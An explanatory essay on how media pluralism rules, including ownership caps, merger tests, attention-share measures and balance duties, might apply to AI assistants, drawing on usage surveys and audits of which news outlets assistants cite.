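# What media pluralism regulation implies for a market of AI assistants

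## What media pluralism rules protect and how assistants handle news

Media pluralism means that many independent sources and viewpoints can reach the public and none dominates. Most democracies regulate newspapers, radio and television to bring this about, and some of the rules go back to the first decades of radio. In the past few years, people have also started to get news and answers to political questions from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer in their own words, often after searching the web. A search engine gives readers a list of results to choose from, but an assistant picks the sources and writes the text, so much of the choosing is done before the reader sees anything.

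### Why democracies regulate media for diversity

Media companies fall under competition law like any other business. If two newspaper groups want to merge, a competition authority looks at whether readers or advertisers would pay more or get a worse product. A merger between groups that publish in different cities and share no advertisers does little harm by that test, but it may put half the country's press under one owner in an election year. Pluralism rules exist to address this concentration of ownership. EU merger law allows a member state to act to protect media plurality even when a merger raises no competition concern, according to *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

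German lawyers use the term *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, for the ability of an owner or intermediary to influence what the public thinks. This is a form of political power, because a proprietor who reaches a third of the voters can help decide which scandals last and which candidates look credible, and the voters cannot remove the proprietor. Politicians may also adjust their policies in advance to stay on good terms with the proprietor, who can therefore have influence without ever instructing the newsroom. For these reasons, ownership rules try to disperse opinion power without waiting for proof that somebody has abused it.

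Broadcasting added a physical reason for regulation, because two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. Governments therefore had to license a few broadcasters and turn the rest away. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that gave people attacked on air a chance to reply. The Court reasoned that the state could require a licence holder to share its frequency because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. It never extended that reasoning to newspapers.

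Cable, satellite and the internet have largely ended the shortage of channels, and no physical limit applies to the number of assistants. Brogi and Albanesi argue that the scarcity has only changed its form. When a few platforms and AI systems control visibility, distribution and revenue, fewer voices can again reach the public, however many exist. This is a weaker basis for regulation than the physical limit on frequencies, because a regulator has to prove with figures that a market has a bottleneck, and a new competitor may remove it. The argument from opinion power does not depend on a scarcity of channels, and it applies more easily to assistants, provided that enough people use them.

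### Diversity between outlets, within outlets and in what people see

A country can get media diversity in two ways. External pluralism comes from having several independent outlets, each free to take its own line. Internal pluralism requires a single outlet to present several viewpoints. For example, ten partisan newspapers with ten owners provide mostly external pluralism, while a single national broadcaster that gives every party a turn provides mostly internal pluralism. In Europe, according to Brogi and Albanesi, internal pluralism came first, inside public broadcasting, and external pluralism became a policy aim when governments opened the market to private channels. The European Court of Human Rights accepts both as legitimate aims for rules that restrict free expression, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

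Either idea could apply to assistants. A country might want several assistants with different outlooks, or it might want each assistant to present several views. Achieving one does not ensure the other. If every assistant gives the same careful two-sided summary, each is internally plural, but the market offers no variety of outlook.

Philip Napoli's "Deconstructing the Diversity Principle" (1999) distinguishes three kinds of diversity. Source diversity concerns who owns and produces the material, content diversity concerns the range of topics and viewpoints in it, and exposure diversity concerns the range of sources and views that people actually encounter. Policymakers had tended to assume that more sources would lead to more varied content, and that more varied content would lead to more varied consumption. Both assumptions can be wrong, since two stations with different owners may read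 out the same agency report, and a household with a hundred channels may watch only one.

Assistants complicate both links. "Source" now has two meanings, the company that runs the assistant and the outlets whose reporting goes into the answer, and counting one does not measure the other. Exposure also changes, because someone who buys one paper at a newsstand at least sees its rivals' headlines, while an assistant's user normally sees a single answer. Any diversity has to be within that answer, unless the user follows the links or asks a second assistant.

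The existing rules fall into four families:

- **Ownership limits** cap the number of outlets, or the share of the audience, that one owner may control.
- **Carriage duties** bind distributors such as cable companies. A must-carry rule obliges them to transmit specified channels or content, and a prominence duty obliges them to make it easy to find.
- **Balance duties** require one outlet, usually a broadcaster, to cover the main sides of a controversy or to treat parties fairly at elections.
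- **Public provision** means that the public pays for a broadcaster, at arm's length from ministers, to supply news that the market would not.

Ownership limits mainly serve external pluralism, while balance duties serve internal pluralism. Prominence duties come closest to regulating exposure, but viewers still choose what to watch.

### One political question, step by step

If a voter in London asks an assistant a month before an election whether the government should cap rents, several organisations will already have shaped the reply.

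The first is the developer, the company that trained the base model, which is a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. During that training the model learns to predict how passages continue, and it picks up arguments about rent control, including economists' objections, tenants' testimony and the vocabulary of whichever newspapers were in the collection. The developer's data team decides which documents to collect, filter out or repeat, within the limits set by copyright and publishers' blocks on crawling. The nearest equivalent for an editor is deciding whom to hire and what to keep in the archive, though the comparison is loose because the data team may have made its choices without considering rents.

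Post-training turns a base model into an assistant with a particular manner and limits. Human raters and automated graders score sample answers against the developer's written guidelines, and the training pushes the model towards answers like those that score well. The developer decides at this stage whether the assistant will recommend a policy, lay out the arguments or decline to take a side. These decisions correspond to a newspaper's editorial line and house style.

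The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's question. The operator may be the developer or another company that has built a product on the developer's model, so two products with different owners can share almost all of their training. The operator might tell the model to stay neutral on party politics or to assume the reader is British. These instructions resemble an editor's morning memo to the newsroom, and the operator can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model.

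If the question seems to need current information, the assistant searches for documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer, a step called retrieval. The search index, which may belong to a different company, returns candidates, and the operator's software passes a few of them to the model. This resembles sourcing at a news desk, where journalists choose which reports to rely on and whom to call. An editor can also hold a story until the facts are clearer, and Google makes a similar choice. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes how Google switches off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for certain news queries, chiefly breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. Summaries remain available for background questions, and the voter's question about rents is closer to those than to breaking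 news.

Publishers also have limited control over retrieval. Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox*, written after Google began rolling out its conversational AI Mode in Europe in October 2025, explains that publishers could use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of some model training, but not out of AI Overviews. To stay out of those summaries, a publisher had to restrict the snippets shown from its pages across Google's services, which meant it also lost visibility in ordinary search.

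Some AI companies pay publishers for access to their work, much as newspapers subscribe to news agencies. Brogi and Albanesi point out that the technology companies mostly control who gets a licence and on what terms, so publishers in small markets and less widely spoken languages are most likely to miss out. More licensing money does not necessarily mean more pluralism. As Wolters Kluwer's article stresses, European monitoring of pluralism looks at access and at diversity of ownership, content and viewpoint, not at publishers' profits. A few large deals could keep some newsrooms solvent while leaving the assistant's answer about rents as narrow as before.

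The model then writes the answer, putting one argument first, giving another only a subordinate clause, and presenting a disputed finding as something "economists generally agree" on or "some economists argue". In a newsroom, the reporter and sub-editor make these choices, and an editor can read the page before publication. An assistant's developer and operator set its general tendencies, but no person chooses the sentences or reads them before the user does, and two voters who type the same words may get somewhat different texts. This is hard to fit into European law, where the definition of a media service depends on "editorial responsibility".

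Finally, the company's product designers decide whether the answer shows links, how many, and whether the outlet's name is visible or hidden behind a small icon. News editors make similar choices when they attribute material and add a "read more" box at the end of an article. Many users read only the generated text, so the links may affect the outlets' income more than they affect what the voter learns.

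A newspaper's editor is responsible for nearly all of these decisions, but with an assistant they are divided among a developer, an operator, an index provider and the publishers. A rule aimed at one of them can therefore leave the others unaffected. For example, if a law required the operator to retrieve a public broadcaster's report on rents, the model could still write an answer without using it.

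### How many people use assistants for news

How much this matters now depends on how many people use assistants for news, and the published figures differ widely. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, reports the results of its large annual survey in *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). It also runs a separate survey of attitudes to AI in fewer countries, and Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports the latest results. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its own figures in *News Report 2026* (2026).

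| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, Digital News Report | About 97,500 people in 48 markets | Standalone chatbot used for news in the last week | 10% (UK: 4%) |
| Same survey | Same | AI named as main source of news | 1% |
| Simon | Six countries polled since 2024 | Generative AI used for news, weekly | 9% |
| Ofcom | 5,397 UK adults | AI tools used for news in the past month | 21% |

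The two surveys' British figures are hard to reconcile. The Reuters Institute found 4%, the lowest of its 48 markets, while Ofcom found 21%. Timing cannot explain the gap, because the fieldwork overlapped. YouGov questioned people for the Reuters Institute in January and February 2026 (*Methodology*), and Ofcom's fieldwork ran from November 2025 to March 2026. Sampling cannot explain it either. Ofcom conducted 1,679 of its interviews face to face (*Annex Methodologies*, 2026), while the Reuters Institute polled only online, which it says tends to overstate online habits and so should have raised its figure.

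The wording of the surveys better explains the gap between the Reuters Institute's 4% and Ofcom's 21%. The Reuters Institute asked which sources people had "used in the last week as a source of news", according to its press release (2026). Ofcom asked about the past month, so it also counted people who consult an assistant only every two or three weeks. It had also broadened its definition of news and encouraged people to include passive and incidental use, and it warns that the new approach raised reported consumption on every platform. The range of products may explain some of the gap, since the Reuters Institute counted only standalone chatbots. It cannot explain all of it, because *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that 13% of Ofcom's respondents had used ChatGPT, itself a standalone chatbot, to find out about current events. So 4% is roughly the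 share of Britons who treat a chatbot as one of their regular news sources, and 21% is roughly the share who have recently learned something about current events from AI.

For someone worried about opinion power, the wider measure is probably better, but even it may be too narrow, because the voter who asked about rents might not describe that as getting news. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, and that 57% had seen or engaged with AI answers in search results. Most of those queries will have had nothing to do with politics, so these figures are rough upper bounds on how many people get political information this way.

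A service can also reach many people without their depending on it for news. Ofcom found that only 5% of UK adults rely solely on online intermediaries for news, and the BBC still reaches 77%. People who use chatbots for news tend to use other news sources heavily too, so they are the least likely to rely on a single source. In the Digital News Report, 38% of them belong to the most engaged segment of the audience, compared with 22% of all respondents.

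Use of AI chatbots for news is growing overall, but not clearly in every country. Weekly use rose from 7% to 10% across the Digital News Report's markets and doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain, but the Reuters Institute saw no increase in the United States, the UK, France or Germany. It does not treat changes of two points or less as meaningful, so slow growth from a base of 4% would not show. In the six countries Simon surveyed, the share rose from 3% to 6% to 9% in two years. Low trust might limit use, since only 20% of people worldwide trust news from chatbots and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. But people may also come to trust what they already use. Convenience seems to matter more than trust. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% gave reliability.

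These figures support starting to measure assistants' reach in news now, while habits are still forming, but not emergency rules that assume assistants already dominate the news. Habits are forming particularly among the young, and 37% of Britons aged 25 to 34 told Ofcom they had used AI for news in the past month. The choice of measure may also matter legally. In *Google LLC and others v. Russia* (2025), which Brogi and Albanesi cite, the European Court of Human Rights said that intermediaries with a curatorial or editorial role have duties of care that may grow with the reach of what they circulate. A British regulator applying that principle to assistants would first have to decide whether their reach is 4% or 21%.

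## Limits on ownership and audience share

Reach figures matter most for ownership limits, because a single number determines whether a limit on one owner's share of the media applies. Lawmakers have to choose what goes into that number, where to set the limit, and what should happen to an owner who exceeds it. They made these choices for television and print, and many do not carry over to assistants.

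### The main caps and merger tests

In the United States, one company may not own television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's television households. Congress set the figure in 2004, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the stations, applies it. The FCC counts every household in a station's market, whether or not it watches the station. For UHF stations, it counts only half the households, a discount left over from when UHF signals were hard to pick up. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households and stay within the cap. The FCC reopened the rule for comment in June 2025, and that August Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, agreed to buy its rival Tegna. By Nexstar's account, the merged group would reach about 80% of households, which would exceed the cap even with the discount, so the deal needed a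 waiver or a new rule.

German law bases its limit on actual viewing instead. Under the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the sixteen federal states, regulators presume that a company has dominant opinion power once its channels take 30% of television viewing over a year. The threshold falls to 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its television and other media activities together give it as much influence as a 30% share of viewing would. A company presumed to have this power cannot add channels and must give up holdings or take other steps, such as giving airtime to independent producers.

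Weighing television against other media has proved difficult. In 2005 the publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22% of viewing. The KEK, the national commission on media concentration, converted Springer's newspapers, magazines and websites into equivalent points of television share, arrived at a total above 42%, and objected to the deal. Springer dropped the bid, and German courts later ruled that the objection was unlawful. The test still starts from television share, so a company without channels cannot trigger the presumption, however many people ask its assistant about politics.

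Britain has one main numerical limit on cross-ownership. A newspaper group with 20% or more of national circulation may not own 20% or more of a company that holds a licence for Channel 3, the largest commercial television network. Other media mergers are subject to a public interest test. If the minister intervenes, Ofcom reports on how the merger would affect media plurality, and the minister then decides whether to block it or attach conditions.

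UK Parliament's *The future of news*, a 2024 report by a House of Lords committee, found these rules poorly suited to AI. Ofcom had asked in 2021 for the test to cover online news publishers, but the government took three years to start consulting on the change. It still planned to exclude aggregators and other online intermediaries, partly because including them might catch too many firms. The committee replied that Parliament could limit the rule to the largest intermediaries, and that the rule places little burden on a company unless a minister investigates it. The committee also thought that technology firms that write news summaries were starting to act as publishers.

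The American and German limits, and Britain's cross-ownership rule, depend on broadcasting licences. A regulator can refuse to issue a licence or to approve its transfer, but nobody needs a licence to run an assistant. A cap on assistants would need to be enforced in some other way, such as by fines or an order to sell part of the business.

Merger control needs no licence, and the European Union has chosen that route. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. It requires every member state to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence, but it sets no threshold. The assessor has to consider five matters, which Taillé-Polian (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, lists for the French parliament:

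- the expected effect on public opinion and on the range of media services, including the online environment and the parties' other businesses
- the safeguards for editorial independence
- whether the companies could survive without the merger
- where relevant, the European Commission's findings on media freedom in its annual rule-of-law report
- any commitments the companies offer

Article 22 covers a merger if at least one party is a media service provider or an online platform that gives access to media content, so it would apply if an AI company bought a newspaper. It is less clear whether it would apply to a merger between two AI companies. In EU law an online platform stores material for its users and disseminates it to the public, whereas an assistant composes a private answer. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, describe the status of language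 models under these definitions as contested, and expect most generative AI products to fall outside the rules for very large platforms. An AI company might count as a media service provider if it had editorial control over part of its service, but it would have good reason to deny having that control.

The rule also depends on national governments to apply it. *Between the cracks* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a merger assessment is only as independent as the national regulator that makes it, and cites Hungary's media law of 2011 as a warning. Other countries have been slow to act. In France, a member of parliament introduced a bill to give the media regulator, Arcom, its tasks under the Act in October 2026, fourteen months after Article 22 took effect (Satellifacts, *Céline Calvez : une PPL pour finaliser la mise en œuvre de l'EMFA*, 2026).

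### What a cap would count

The American measure, potential reach, would be useless for assistants because anyone with an internet connection can open any of them. The market leader and a student's project would both count as reaching the whole country, so a regulator would have to measure actual use.

Counting users is easiest, but the companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in March 2026, and Google reported more than 900 million monthly users of Gemini in May. Both figures appear in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion from the French competition authority on AI agents, its term for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The authority also notes that people often use several assistants, so percentages of users can add up to far more than 100. A headcount also treats someone who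 asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who asks about rent policy every evening.

Questions would be a better unit if a regulator could separate the political ones from the rest. Only the companies hold the logs, and somebody would have to decide whether a question about a landlord's notice period is political. The volume of text a model processes is a poor substitute, because far more of it comes from automated work than from conversation. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that a task in which the model acts on its own can use up to 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary one. Measured by text volume, a company with many programmers among its customers could appear to have a major influence on public opinion.

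Measuring audience share by time spent has the opposite fault, because it can understate an assistant's influence. A reader may spend ten minutes comparing articles on rent control, or thirty seconds reading an assistant's summary of them, and the summary may have just as much influence. Saving time is one of the main reasons people use such summaries.

"Media Power" (2018), by the economist Andrea Prat, proposes a measure that deals with some of these problems. An owner's attention share is the share of a person's news consumption that goes to that owner's outlets, averaged across the population. Each person counts equally, however much news they consume. Suppose Anna gets all her news from an assistant, in ten minutes a day, while Ben spends ten minutes with the same assistant and ninety with television. The assistant has 20 of their 110 minutes, or 18% of total time. But it has 100% of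 Anna's attention and 10% of Ben's, so its attention share is 55%. The higher figure is better for judging opinion power, because Anna's vote counts as much as Ben's and the assistant is her only source of news.

Prat then asked how far an owner with a given attention share could push an election in the worst case. In a simple version of the model, all voters are alike, believe what they read, and vote for candidate B if more than half of the reports they see favour B. Honest outlets favour B in a fraction *q* of their reports, which reflects B's merits. An owner with attention share *a* always favours B, so the fraction of reports voters see that favour B is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. B can now win with *q* as low as (½ − *a*)/(1 − *a*), instead of ½. Dividing that reduction by ½ gives *a*/(1 − *a*), the index of the owner's power. The index is 0.25 with 20% of attention, 0.5 with a third, and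 1 with half, at which point the owner could elect anyone. The index is an upper bound, because real voters notice slant and discount it. A cautious regulator may want an upper bound, and this one can be calculated without proof that the owner has ever slanted anything.

*An analysis of the concentration of attention by media groups in France* (Dejean, Lumeau and Peltier, 2025) applied the measure to a survey of 6,000 people. The four largest groups held 47% of attention. Public broadcasting (Radio France and France Télévisions combined) had the largest share, 19.8%, which corresponds to about 0.25 on Prat's index if every voter divides attention that way. Among the youngest respondents, however, the most powerful group was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which employs no reporters. The method can therefore attribute opinion power to a distributor and, in principle, to an assistant.

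When an assistant summarises a newspaper's article, it is unclear which of them should be credited with the user's attention. The newspaper did the reporting, but the assistant chose the article and wrote the words the user read. Crediting only the newspaper would leave the assistant with no measurable power, while crediting only the assistant would make a newspaper that supplies half the country's answers appear to have no readers. Splitting the credit would require a formula and a record of the sources behind each answer.

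French lawmakers ran into this problem early in 2026 while considering a bill to replace the country's separate caps for press, radio and television. Those caps leave out online newspapers, although about 70% of newspaper circulation is now digital. Taillé-Polian, who wrote the bill, wanted Arcom to calculate each owner's *part d'influence*, or influence share. Arcom would add up the audience of all the owner's news outlets, weight each medium by a coefficient, and consider the type of content, the owner's spread across media and any links between newsrooms. The coefficients follow three criteria from Germany's Constitutional Court: how strongly a medium persuades by combining text, image and sound, how easily people can access it, and how topical it is. An assistant that answers in plain text would score low on persuasion because the criteria don't consider whether a medium adapts its argument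 to the person reading.

*Sous-amendement n° AC24* (Calvez, 2026) proposed adding AI agents to the list of places where an outlet's audience is counted. Calvez argued that assistants summarise, rank and rephrase news, so leaving them out would give an incomplete picture of who influences the public. Taillé-Polian agreed that assistants were displacing search engines, but wanted the bill to deal with publishers and warned that extending it further might leave it with no effect. The committee rejected the proposal.

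Even if the proposal had passed, it would not have measured OpenAI's power. The bill adds up the audiences of outlets with a common owner, wherever people come across them, so someone who read *Le Figaro*'s reporting through ChatGPT would have raised the influence share of *Le Figaro*'s owner. To include OpenAI, Parliament would also have had to change the definition of a news medium to cover AI assistants.

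### The app, the model and the cloud

After a regulator chooses a unit for measuring audience share, it still has to decide whose share to add up, because apps with different owners may run on the same model, and different models may run in the same company's data centres.

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In the following invented market, five companies each own one app, labelled A to E. Apps B and C run on A's model, and all but E rent computing from the same cloud provider.

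| App | Share of use | Model developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | A | North |
| B | 20% | A | North |
| C | 15% | A | North |
| D | 10% | D | North |
| E | 5% | E | South |
| **HHI** | **3,250** (by app) | **7,350** (by model) | **9,050** (by cloud) |

The app-level figure is 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250. At the model level, A's developer has 85% of use, so the figure is 7,225 + 100 + 25 = 7,350. At the cloud level, it is 9,025 + 25 = 9,050. The companies and their customers are the same in all three columns, but the market looks about as concentrated as one with three equal competitors when measured by app, and close to a monopoly when measured by cloud.

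The choice of layer also changes which events a regulator would notice. If B bought C, the app-level HHI would rise by 600 points and a merger authority would take an interest, although the model-level HHI would stay the same. If B dropped A's model and trained its own, the model-level HHI would fall from 7,350 to 4,750. That would do far more to disperse control over what users read, but ownership registers don't record the end of a supply contract. B could also switch back a year later without needing approval.

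The Autorité de la concurrence describes three ways for a company to get a model. It can develop one, rent access to another company's, or download one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Renting creates the strongest dependence, because the developer can change the price or terms, or withdraw the model. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, according to the authority, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off all non-Americans from two of its models, then lifted the order a few weeks later. A company that has downloaded a model keeps its copy in either case, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as more independent, though its assistant may still have inherited most of the original model's outlook.

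Microsoft and OpenAI show how close such a relationship can become while ownership remains separate. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm and had rights to use its models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, though Microsoft has also added Anthropic's. An ownership cap would normally treat Copilot and ChatGPT as competitors with different owners, and they do compete for customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had closed an inquiry into the partnership in March 2025. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but found that this had not become control, so there was no merger for it to review.

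Traditional media have the same gap. In the French committee debate reproduced in Taillé-Polian's report, Béatrice Piron objected that Germany's 30% threshold had not stopped the publisher Madsack from supplying content to more than ninety media brands. Those brands have many owners, but their readers may be reading the same national pages.

Seipp and colleagues call technology companies' control over systems on which the media depend "infrastructural power", and argue that EU law largely fails to address it. Newspapers increasingly use AI to gather, write and distribute news, so a newspaper that competes with an assistant for readers may also be a customer of the company behind it. Unlike an editor, a cloud provider does not normally choose the words in an answer about rents, but it can raise prices or refuse service. An assessment of opinion power should therefore give most weight to the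 app and model layers. The cloud figure is more useful as a warning about how many assistants might fail, or come under pressure, at the same time.

Published market shares cover only the app layer. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, which cites the research firm Sensor Tower, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. The HHI would be at least 2,350 if the three had equal shares, and higher if they didn't. ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time, according to the headline of a press report that the authority cites. In France, ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors in September 2025, more than any other assistant. Most respondents to the authority's consultation saw American companies as dominant, and several named Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, as the main or only European alternative.

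These are shares of all use, and nobody publishes an equivalent for political questions. Anthropic is best known for its programming tool, so its share of the total may be a poor guide to its share of news use. A count of Gemini's users would understate Google's reach, because many people read Google's generated answers on the search page without opening Gemini.

### Whether more owners bring more views

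Ownership limits rest on the assumption, which Napoli questioned, that more owners will produce a wider range of views. Peter Steiner showed how this assumption can fail in a 1952 article on radio. In his example, applied here to assistants, 78 of 100 users want type A, 15 want type B and 7 want type C, and each will use no other type. A might give cautious two-sided summaries, while B and C argue from a definite political position. Each company offers one type and seeks as many users as possible, and companies that offer the same type divide its users equally.

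The first company offers A and gets 78 users. A second would get 15 by offering B but 39 by sharing A, so it also offers A. A third does the same, because A would still bring it 26. With three competing owners, 78 users have three nearly identical assistants and the other 22 have none. A monopolist with three assistants would gain nothing by duplicating its own product, so it would offer A, B and C and serve everyone. If more competing companies enter one at a time, the fourth gets 19.5 users from A and the fifth 15.6. The sixth would get only 13 from A, so it offers B and gets 15. The fourteenth is the first to offer C.

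The result depends on its assumptions. If the people who prefer B or C would accept A when they had nothing better, the monopolist could keep all 100 with A alone and save the cost of the other two. Steiner's monopolist also cares only about audience size, whereas ownership rules are motivated by the fear of a proprietor with other aims, such as political ones. Steiner's model still fits assistants in one respect. The Autorité de la concurrence expects companies to compete on the quality of their answers where the underlying AI models no longer set them apart. That gives several companies a reason to improve the same cautious summary, but no reason to serve a minority.

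France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, made a similar point about media groups when it advised parliament on Taillé-Polian's bill. The court said in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) that no study had shown that a group's growth always harms pluralism, and that owners may benefit from keeping their outlets distinct and independent. It concluded that a regulator should have to demonstrate the harm in each case rather than presume it.

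Research on newspapers supports the view that audiences influence slant more than owners do. In "What Drives Media Slant?" (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the language of American daily newspapers with the phrases that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress. Using "death tax" made a newspaper sound more Republican, and using "estate tax" made it sound more Democratic. A newspaper's slant closely followed its local readers' politics, and readers' preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant between newspapers. Ownership explained far less. Once the researchers allowed for geography, two newspapers in the same chain were hardly more alike than two with different owners.

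Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found a different result for local television in "Local News and National Politics" (2019). They compared news programmes on stations that the Sinclair group bought in 2017 with those on other stations in the same markets, before and after the purchase. After Sinclair took over, its new stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their slant moved to the right. If Sinclair had been responding to local demand, competing stations should have moved in the same direction or Sinclair's audience should have grown, but its stations lost a few viewers relative to the others. The loss was small enough for an owner to accept in exchange for a different editorial line or cheaper programmes made centrally.

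The two studies are compatible. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the typical newspaper chain at one point in time, and a typical chain may not want to impose a political line. Martin and McCrain follow what happened when one owner took over. Ownership limits are therefore easier to justify as protection against an unusual owner than as a way to produce variety in ordinary times.

Assistants probably resemble Sinclair's stations more than they resemble local newspapers. A newspaper in a conservative town has a reason to lean right, but a national assistant serves every town and gets no such clear signal from its users. The developer also makes training decisions centrally, and a change reaches every user without passing through a local newsroom that might resist it. However, users who notice a change and dislike it can try a rival immediately. Neither study tested assistants, and measured differences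 between assistants are a better guide than analogy.

### Competition as a remedy

Kuenzler and Schmid argue that competition is a necessary part of any answer to bias in language models. If it is easy to enter the market, no small group of companies can decide which perspectives the public sees. Models that are about equally accurate overall may also lean in different directions on particular questions, so not everybody picks up the same errors. Kuenzler and Schmid rely heavily on the weakness of the alternatives. A rule about content requires somebody to decide which answers are biased, which competition does not, and it gives governments a way to put pressure on companies.

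They do not think rivalry is enough by itself, because companies that earn money from attention may compete to hold users' interest instead of informing them. They therefore also want users to have a say in the data, training and evaluation of the models. That would come close to meeting Steiner's objection, because the 15 people who want B could adjust a model to suit themselves without waiting for a sixth company. But they could also use that control to avoid every view except their own, so each user would get a narrower range of answers even as the market became more diverse.

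The case for competition is weaker if few companies can afford to compete. The Autorité de la concurrence distinguishes between entering the market and growing in it. A newcomer can launch an assistant fairly cheaply by renting or downloading a model, though renting adds a new owner only at the app layer, not at the model layer. Growing is much harder. Microsoft can put Copilot into Office, Google can put Gemini into Android, and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp, while a newcomer has to find its users one by one. Established companies also learn from their users' questions, and some have their own search technology and agreements with publishers. The authority regards this data advantage as particularly strong for general-purpose and news assistants, the two kinds that matter most for pluralism. Running costs rise with every question and can far exceed the cost of training, so a small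 company still needs capital even if it succeeds.

Companies can enter the market despite high fixed costs. As the authority acknowledges, OpenAI and Anthropic both became leaders without controlling the whole chain from chips to customers. But both had backing from larger technology companies. If every successful newcomer needs such a backer, the market may have fewer independent owners than brands.

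Some politicians draw the opposite conclusion and would let national media companies merge until they are large enough to compete with the technology companies. In the French committee debate recorded in Taillé-Polian's report, Philippe Ballard called for more concentration to fight the platforms. Erwan Balanant objected that concentration was the reason the platforms were harmful. Ballard answered that all of France's television channels together could spend about 2 billion dollars a year on programmes, compared with Netflix's 20 billion. The attention figures give Ballard little support. The abandoned merger of the broadcasters TF1 and M6 would have removed an independent owner, and Dejean and colleagues found that it would have made the French market more concentrated without displacing either the public broadcasters or Meta from the lead.

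Merger rules also do nothing about a company that grows by attracting users. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and reached more than 900 million weekly users without taking over a competing assistant, so Article 22 would not have applied. A cap on audience share would limit such growth, but it would punish a company for being popular, an idea France's Constitutional Council rejected in 1984. According to the Conseil d'État, the Constitutional Council held that a circulation cap would violate freedom of communication if a newspaper could breach it by gaining readers or because its rivals lost theirs. It held that this would harm the owner and, even more, the readers. It accepted the caps in that year's press law only because they applied to acquisitions and left newspapers free to grow on their own.

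For the same reason, the Conseil d'État advised in January 2026 that a strict cap on a group's influence share would probably be unconstitutional. It suggested that exceeding the threshold should instead start an investigation by Arcom, which would check whether the group's outlets were pluralistic in practice, recommend changes if they were not, and order a sale only as a last resort. Deputies rewrote the bill along these lines. The provisional text after the sitting of 12 February (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à empêcher la constitution de monopoles économiques*, 2026) lets Arcom follow its review with recommendations, orders and penalties.

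A threshold of this kind suits assistants better than a cap because it allows for growth and does not require the regulator to treat size as proof of harm. Its weakness is the final remedy, a forced sale. A press group with too much influence can sell one newspaper and so add an independent owner to the market, but an assistant is a single product, and its new owner would have the same share of the public's questions.

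An investigation would therefore have to lead to other measures. The Autorité de la concurrence recommends several that could help: close scrutiny of large technology companies' stakes in and partnerships with rival assistants, a real choice of assistant on devices and in office software, the ability for users to take their data to a competitor, and fair access to the cloud marketplaces where developers sell their models. These measures make it easier for another owner to reach the public, but they don't require that owner's assistant to answer a question about rents differently or to draw on different newspapers.

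## Which news outlets assistants draw on

Assistants with different owners may still rely on the same few newspapers. Several research groups have checked this by asking assistants news questions and counting the outlets they cite. Most of these audits find that each assistant relies heavily on a few outlets, but those outlets vary between assistants. The BBC, for example, is the main source for some assistants but is not cited by others.

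### What the audits found

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the leading outlet's share of all links to news publishers.

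| Tool | Leading news outlet | Answers citing it | Its share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

ChatGPT's next most common sources were Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. It cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none, so it rarely linked to Britain's right-leaning newspapers. The sample is small, so the gap between the Telegraph and the Sun could be chance, but the gap between 58% and the Telegraph's 4% is too large for that. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. An AI model wrote the queries, which covered celebrities and sport as well as politics.

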